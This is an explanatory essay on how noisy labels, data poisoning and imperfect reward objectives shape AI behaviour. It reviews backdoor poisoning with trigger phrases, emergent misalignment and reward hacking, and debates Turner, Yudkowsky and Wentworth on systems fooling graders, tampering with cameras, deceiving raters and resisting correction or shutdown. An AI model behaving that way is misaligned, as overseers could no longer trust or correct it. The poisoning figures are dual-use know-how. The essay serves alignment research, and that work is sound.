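Without the request for a Python string, misalignment stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1 in both mixtures. When the request was included, even 5% insecure code caused some misalignment. Training on good data afterwards can also hide misalignment without removing it. Wang and colleagues had reduced misalignment on their questions to 0.1% with about 120 examples of secure code, but Dubiński and colleagues could still elicit misalignment with coding cues after training on 10,000 ordinary examples.

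Good examples also dilute bad ones less when the bad ones share a distinctive cue. Ana's wrong labels compete with correct labels on similar photographs, so their share of the data matters. But if a rare phrase appears only in bad examples, the good ones never contradict what the model learns about it. That may explain a result from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch on data that included documents linking a trigger phrase to gibberish. Models of every size learned to write gibberish after the phrase when the data included 250 such documents, but none did with 100.

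| Model size | Bad documents | Share of training text |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 250 | 0.0035% |
| 13 billion parameters | 250 | 0.00016% |

If the effect depended on the share of bad documents rather than their number, the larger model would have needed about 5,400 of them. The pattern also held in fine-tuning, where raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. A safety rule that allows a fixed percentage of bad data would therefore allow a larger amount as training sets grow.

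The figure of 250 applies to one simple behaviour in models of up to 13 billion parameters and isn't a general threshold. The researchers didn't test whether the behaviour survives later safety training, but in a related experiment further training on clean text gradually weakened it.

Clean data can make bad examples more effective. The simplest demonstration in *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) used a network that already recognised handwritten digits. The researchers trained it further on 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the corner and the label "7", along with correctly labelled pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9. When they then tested it on new pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9 with the patch, it labelled only 9.8% of them "7". Adding 9,000 correctly labelled pictures of 0 to 4 without the patch raised the figure to 60.5%.

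In the first version, the network could fit the wrong labels by learning that the digits 0 to 4 count as 7. The clean pictures ruled that out, leaving the patch as the explanation. With 9,000 more pictures of the other digits instead, the figure fell to 6.2%.

The same thing happened in a language model, Qwen3-8B. Training on 5,000 examples linked to the name "Michael" had no visible effect. With 100,000 similar clean examples added, the model answered 72% of prompts containing that name in German. Clarke and colleagues propose a simple formula for the strength of the learned behaviour when the cue is present:

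*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*_p + *c*/(*a* + *q* × *n*_c)).

Here *n*_p is the number of bad examples, *n*_c is the number of clean ones, and *q* measures how similar the two kinds are, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* describe how hard it is for training to change the model's response to the task and to the cue, respectively. With the researchers' illustrative values of *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, and *q* at 1, the formula gives 3% for the 5,000 bad examples alone and 76% with the clean ones added. The number of bad examples limits the effect, because *L* can't exceed 1/(1 + *c*/*n*_p) however much clean data there is. In the experiments, Qwen needed about 500 bad examples. The formula doesn't explain why another model, Gemma, learned the behaviour from 50,000 bad examples with no clean data.

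Most of this evidence comes from two small language models and artificial data, but the effect extends to misalignment. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen on 970 examples of cheating on minor tasks, each with an instruction that invited the cheating. When given that instruction, the model gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of unrelated questions, compared with 4.3% before training. When they replaced all but 194 of the cheating examples with honest answers to similar tasks, the rate rose to 15.7%. With maths problems as the replacements, it was 6.0%.

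## The argument that an alignment objective need not be exact

A few hundred bad examples can change how a language model behaves on unrelated subjects, yet a network can learn to read digits when about 90% of its labels are wrong. In debates about alignment, people have cited the digits result, from Rolnick and colleagues, as grounds for optimism. If networks can learn despite that much error, perhaps designers don't have to state exactly what they want from an AI system. The argument has three premises:

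- Networks trained on very wrong signals still learn the intended rule.
- The errors in alignment objectives resemble the errors in those signals.
- The tolerance that researchers have measured is the kind that alignment needs.

If all three are true, an inexact objective can be good enough.

The premise about learning the intended rule holds only if the errors don't form a rival rule that is equally common and easy to learn, like the single false rule behind half of Krestnikov's mathematics solutions. The argument therefore depends largely on whether the errors in alignment objectives form such a rule.

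Few people on either side think that an objective must be exact; they disagree about which errors are tolerable. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky (2022), an early and prominent writer on the dangers of advanced AI, would settle for a powerful and useful system with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, though he is often taken to demand perfection. Christiano has said that a reward only has to track what people want closely enough that an agent can't predict where the two differ in the situations it can reach. This standard is still demanding, because a more capable agent can predict more.

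### Turner's case

Turner's 2022 essay *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* criticises a plan in which designers write an objective that captures what they want very accurately, train a system on it, and get the system to care only about scoring well. Turner argues, without relying on noise experiments, that meeting this standard is unnecessary and probably harder than achieving alignment itself.

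A reward affects a network only by changing its weights. When a trainer rewards a robot for putting away rubbish, the update strengthens whatever calculations led the robot to do so. Turner compares the reward to a chisel, which can shape a statue without looking like it. Someone teaching a dog to stand on its hind legs may begin by giving it a treat for lifting its front paws. Lifting its paws is a poor description of what the trainer wants, but rewarding it helps the dog learn to stand.

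The essay then turns to what a trained system cares about, meaning what its decisions depend on. It compares a diamond robot, which chooses plans that will produce diamonds, with a grade robot, which chooses plans that a grader will expect to produce diamonds. The grade robot gains from any plan that fools the grader. Turner is 95% confident that such plans exist for any realistic grader, because a very capable system can search an enormous number of plans. The diamond robot has no reason to look for ways to fool the grader, since doing so produces no diamonds.

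In another of Turner's examples, a trainer watches a robot through one-way glass and rewards it whenever it seems to reach a gold coin. A convincing video screen in place of the glass would fool the trainer. But if training has made the robot care about gold coins, this flaw in the reward does no harm, because a screen would not get the robot any coins.

Turner's main evidence comes from people. The brain's reward system shapes what people value, but people don't simply pursue its signals. For example, a soldier may jump on a grenade to save friends. The essay also describes a patient who could stimulate an electrode in her brain by pressing a button, and who neglected her family and hygiene over two years to keep pressing it. The human reward system is therefore a bad thing to maximise, yet it has helped produce people who care about each other.

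Turner accepts that better rewards are better, other things being equal. In chess, where a program can check who won, Turner would reward winning.

### What noise experiments can support

Experiments with noisy labels support one part of this case, that a network can end up better than its training signal. Du and colleagues' small transformer gave correct answers to sums that had only wrong answers in its training data, and student models in weak-to-strong experiments usually outperform their teachers.

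Experiments with noisy labels can't show that a robot would come to care about diamonds instead of grades. An image classifier makes no plans, so it can't seek out photographs that its labeller would get wrong. A robot that cares about diamonds has no motive to fool its grader, but this follows from the description of the robot and needs no experiment. Whether training would produce such a robot is an empirical question, and Turner's evidence is mostly a comparison with people. Turner grants that brains and AI systems differ substantially in what they tend to learn, but still counts the comparison as evidence.

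Experiments with faulty verifiers raise a different problem, because a policy can exploit an error without looking for it. Egashira and colleagues' small policies had no concept of a verifier, but once they produced the word "python" by chance, training reinforced it. Turner's argument addresses systems that search for errors in their grades. Training can still reinforce behavior that exploits an error by accident, and on Turner's account that is how a system would acquire unwanted values.

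Yudkowsky agrees that a system doesn't simply adopt the objective it is trained on, but he is more pessimistic. Natural selection favoured people who reproduced, yet people invented contraception. From this he concludes that even training on an exact objective wouldn't make a system pursue it. An exact objective could be both unnecessary, as Turner argues, and insufficient, as Yudkowsky argues.

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, endorses the title of Turner's essay and doesn't think designers should solve outer and inner alignment separately. He still regards mismatches between the reward and the designers' intentions as generally bad. In his view, if a reward arrives exactly when a system behaves as its designers intended, replacing it with one that sometimes arrives at the wrong moment would only make things worse. The dog's early treats are a mismatch that seems to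 help, but the trainer chose it and can end it once the dog stands up, whereas nobody chooses a rater's blind spot or knows when to remove it.

### Two raters with the same error rate

Suppose a company trains an AI adviser by having a rater approve or reject each of its answers, half of which are good. Nora presses the wrong button 5% of the time, at random. Owen never slips, but he approves any answer that flatters him. A tenth of the good answers and a tenth of the bad ones do so. Owen therefore approves a tenth of the bad answers, and since bad answers make up half the total, he is also wrong 5% of the time. Even Youden's index is the same:

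| Rater | Good answers approved | Bad answers approved | Error rate | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | 95% | 5% | 5% | 0.9 |
| Owen | 100% | 10% | 5% | 0.9 |

Flattery does not affect Nora's approval, but Owen approves a flattering bad answer as readily as a good one. That may do little harm on easy questions, because the adviser can also get approval by answering well. But suppose 20% of the questions are too hard for it. If it learns to flatter whenever it is stuck, it will get Owen's approval every time. The company will then see a perfect score, even though Owen's error rate has risen from 5% to 20%.

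Nora would approve 77% of the answers from an equally able adviser, so her company would know that the adviser needs more work. Owen's errors fall on the hard questions, where the company probably most wants help.

Yudkowsky argues that people are more like Owen than Nora because their errors are regular, predictable and easy to describe. The best way to predict their ratings is therefore to predict the errors too. He says a system that learned to maximise those ratings perfectly would kill the raters, because it could get higher ratings by deceiving or replacing them than by doing what they want.

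*On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* is a written dialogue in which Eli Tyre questions this claim and John Wentworth explains it. Wentworth gives everyday examples of how badly people's ratings reflect their experience. Queues may take up 95% of a day at a theme park but only about 30% of the memory of it, so someone who rates the day afterwards will probably rate it too highly. A commenter adds that most people, if asked how much society should spend to save one child from leukaemia, would set no limit because that sounds right. A system that took this answer literally could spend the budget for every other patient on that child.

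The evidence on reward models partly supports Yudkowsky's view. Many raters share simple preferences for length and agreement, and reward models learn them. But many errors in preference data are slips like Nora's. Some patterned errors may also be too complicated to learn. Krestnikov's models, for example, failed to learn mistakes that depended on every number in a problem. Nobody has measured what share of people's errors in judging AI systems are simple enough for a network to learn.

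### Why errors are hard to subtract

If the company knew about Owen's weakness, it could discount his approval of flattering answers. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Christiano explains why this kind of correction is difficult in general. He imagines a developer with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do in every possible situation. The developer must use the table to work out, even roughly, what the person wants.

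More data can't help, because the table is already complete. The developer still needs a way to tell which of the person's choices are mistakes. For example, someone might eat cake every evening and regret it every morning. The table would contain both facts, but the developer couldn't tell from it whether the mistake was eating the cake or regretting it.

A system that only predicts what people do can imitate them but can't do better. To improve on their decisions, it needs a model of their errors that separates the behaviour to keep from the behaviour to drop. Christiano therefore calls the error model "the main affair". The usual models are very simple. Some add random noise to what a perfectly rational person would do, and others assume that people choose at random but favour better options. The Bradley–Terry model is of the second kind, so it treats Owen's weakness for flattery as part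 of what makes an answer good.

Christiano thinks simple error models are good enough in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company. The usual test of a model, how well it predicts, can't identify a better one, because models such as "Owen wants good advice but falls for flattery" and "Owen wants good advice or flattery" predict exactly the same approvals.

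This weakens the comparison with label noise. Researchers who flip the labels on digits know the correct labels, so they can check whether a network has learned them. For the hardest questions about what people want, there may be no known right answers to check against.

### Rare cases with high stakes

Rolnick and colleagues' 91% accuracy on new digits is an average in which every mistake counts the same. *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* predicts that AI systems that do original science will do the equivalent of years of human work and have many opportunities to take irreversible, catastrophic actions.

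Suppose such a system faces 1,000 of these opportunities and has a 0.1% chance of getting each one wrong. The chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Bringing this down to 1% would require an error rate of about one in 100,000. At that rate, a test on 10,000 cases would have a 90% chance of finding no errors, so the test could hardly confirm that a system was safe enough.

The calculation assumes that the errors are independent. If they all came from one flaw that only unusual circumstances trigger, most systems might never make a catastrophic mistake. But copies of the same system would share the flaw, so many of them could fail at once.

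### Conditions that training can't include

In most noise experiments, the test examples come from the same collection as the training examples. Yudkowsky argues that alignment can't work this way, because developers can't let a dangerous system cause a catastrophe and then label that behavior as wrong. They have to train the system where its failures are harmless, then rely on that training where its failures would do harm.

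He also expects a system's abilities to carry over to new conditions better than its goals do. A system with a false belief about how bridges work will make wrong predictions and can learn from them, but no wrong prediction will reveal that its goal matched the intended one only in training.

In the dialogue, Wentworth imagines trainers who put a system in a simulation where it could lock simulated raters into suits that make them press "approve", and who penalise it for doing so. The system might learn not to mistreat people. But if it has an accurate picture of its own training, it might learn only that the real raters, who are watching the simulation, dislike the suits. Either way, it behaves the same in the simulation. A system that learned only to avoid the real raters' disapproval would lock them into the suits once it could reach them.

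Tyre points out that the system has to generalise by the right amount. From penalties for stabbing and shooting people, it should learn something as broad as "don't injure people", or it may find a way of hurting them that nobody thought to penalise. But it shouldn't learn "avoid whatever the raters mark down". Tyre suspects that the system could learn the simpler lesson about injury before it knows much about its training. Wentworth expects it to end up learning to avoid what the raters mark down, for the same reason he gave in the argument about diamonds.

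That disagreement is about how training works in systems more capable than those in the noise experiments. A classifier that has learned to recognise digits from faulty labels has no representation of its own training, so its success isn't evidence for either side.

### Approximately right everywhere

Wentworth doesn't demand an exact objective. He says an approximation is fine as long as it is approximately right everywhere. A short proof shows why this is enough, even for a system that searches very hard. Let *V* be the true value of an option and *U* its score, and suppose that the two never differ by more than ε. If *x* is the option with the highest score and *y* is the one with the highest true value, then

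*V*(*x*) ≥ *U*(*x*) − ε ≥ *U*(*y*) − ε ≥ *V*(*y*) − 2ε.

The system loses at most 2ε, however hard it searches. A small average error doesn't guarantee this, as shown by the example of 1,000 actions where only the worst had a wrong score. Owen's error rate averages 5%, but it is 100% on bad answers that flatter him.

The requirement can be loosened a little. Wentworth notes that large errors in the scores of terrible options may be harmless if those options still score terribly, because a system that maximises the score won't choose them.

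A measure can also fail this test in familiar conditions. At 20, Tyre tried to read as many pages a day as possible and drifted towards light, quick books. These were ordinary books, but their page counts greatly overstated their value.

Some of the more encouraging results about optimisation treat a score as the true value plus an independent error. A commenter on the dialogue objects that this formula assumes every score contains some of the true value. Under unfamiliar conditions, the score and the value might be almost unrelated. Noise experiments can't settle this, because the researchers choose how the errors relate to the truth.

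### Correcting errors during training

Developers don't have to get the objective right at the start if they can notice errors and fix them. Turner would concentrate on early and middle training, when a system is easier to supervise. A system that already cares about people should then want to keep caring about them and avoid changes that might end that care. Turner acknowledges that, for the same reason, a capable system whose bad values have become entrenched could probably resist correction.

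Owen's company could have someone less susceptible to flattery check a sample of his approvals. Similar checks repaired the policy in Moya and colleagues' digit-replacement task. But these checks work only if the checker can see the error. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) consider a system that predicts what cameras will show and searches for actions that lead to good-looking results. Some actions would tamper with the cameras so that they show happy people whatever is happening. A second person watching the same cameras would make the same mistake.

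Tyre suggests that ratings might be safe if the raters knew everything the system knew. Wentworth answers with a qualified "maybe". He adds that developers with that much insight into a system would do better to set its goals directly.

Corrections can introduce new errors. In one of Turner's examples, a system that cares about people has to ask permission before leaving a laboratory. Trainers test it with a scenario in which it believes someone outside will die if it waits. It leaves without asking, and they penalise it. They meant to teach it to ask first, but they may also have made it less inclined to help people in danger.

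Yudkowsky accepts that people solve hard problems by trial and error, but objects that they can't learn from a failure that kills everyone. The method therefore has to succeed before a system becomes that dangerous. Earlier failures would provide useful practice only if the problems of dangerous systems also appear in safer ones, and he expects that many won't.

### Limiting optimisation

A developer can also limit how strongly a system optimises an imperfect reward, so that the reward's errors don't dominate the outcome. Quantilisers, small values of *n* in best-of-*n* sampling, and early stopping all do this, and they can preserve much of the reward's benefit.

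Yudkowsky replies that a weak system may be safe but won't stop somebody else from building a stronger one. This is an argument about competition between developers. It doesn't show that a limited system with an inexact objective would be unsafe, and it is weaker if governments or developers can agree on limits.

This reply is more reassuring for some systems than for others. One commenter on the dialogue thinks that Turner and like-minded researchers imagine much weaker optimisation than Yudkowsky does. The commenter finds Turner's arguments sensible for a system like ChatGPT, which learns by imitating text and from ratings of its individual actions, but much less convincing for a system that can discover and use a great deal of new information.

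### Whether value is fragile

In a 2009 essay, Yudkowsky argued that human value is fragile, meaning that losing a single component could make the future worthless. He imagined a mind with nearly all human values but no sense of boredom. It might fill the future with one excellent experience, repeated forever.

Turner expects AI systems to develop many values and doesn't think all of them have to match ours. A system that cared about both people and paperclips could protect people and make paperclips, just as a shopper who wants apples and bananas can buy both in one trip. But Turner thinks a value has no influence if its strength is below some threshold. A person with a mild urge to avoid spiders may decide the urge is silly and train it away, and a system could do the same with a weak concern for people.

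A simple model shows how both could be right. Suppose a system divides 100 units of resources among ten equally important goods, such as health, friendship and novelty. In one version, the total value is the sum of the square roots of the amounts each good receives. In the other, it is the tenth root of the product of those amounts. The system maximises the right formula except that it gives novelty too little weight.

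| Weight on novelty, compared with the correct one | Value kept if the goods add up | Value kept if they multiply |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 50% | 99% | 98% |
| 1% | 95% | 70% |
| 0% | 95% | 0% |

Even when total value is the product of the goods, halving one good's weight loses very little value. A system that gives novelty a hundredth of its proper weight still keeps 70% of the value, but one that leaves novelty out keeps none. Inexact weights could therefore preserve most of the value even if omitting a component would destroy it. The model leaves out Turner's threshold, which would make very small weights as bad as zero weights.

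Label noise usually makes a signal weaker or less accurate, which is more like a wrong weight than a missing component. A component can be missing even when every label is correct. Tyre imagines giving a system a trillion examples of happy people, at picnics or working hard on something they enjoy. All these people are conscious, so the examples don't show whether consciousness matters. A system that replaced people with unconscious copies that acted as if they were having fun could match every example, but the result would horrify Tyre. Running conscious minds on computers would also depart from the examples, but Tyre thinks that would probably be fine.

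Tyre thinks enough examples might rule out every departure that matters, even though nobody can define happiness precisely. Wentworth also thinks things might turn out all right if a system pursued a "pretty good" concept of happiness, but he doubts that training on ratings would make it pursue that concept instead of the ratings.

A system's values can also be less complete if people can still overrule it. Yudkowsky argues that a system that runs the future by itself would need to want exactly what people would want on reflection, while one that lets people correct it would not. He thinks human values are too complicated to teach the first kind of system on the first try. He considers a correctable system somewhat more achievable but still very hard to build, because almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to avoid being switched off.
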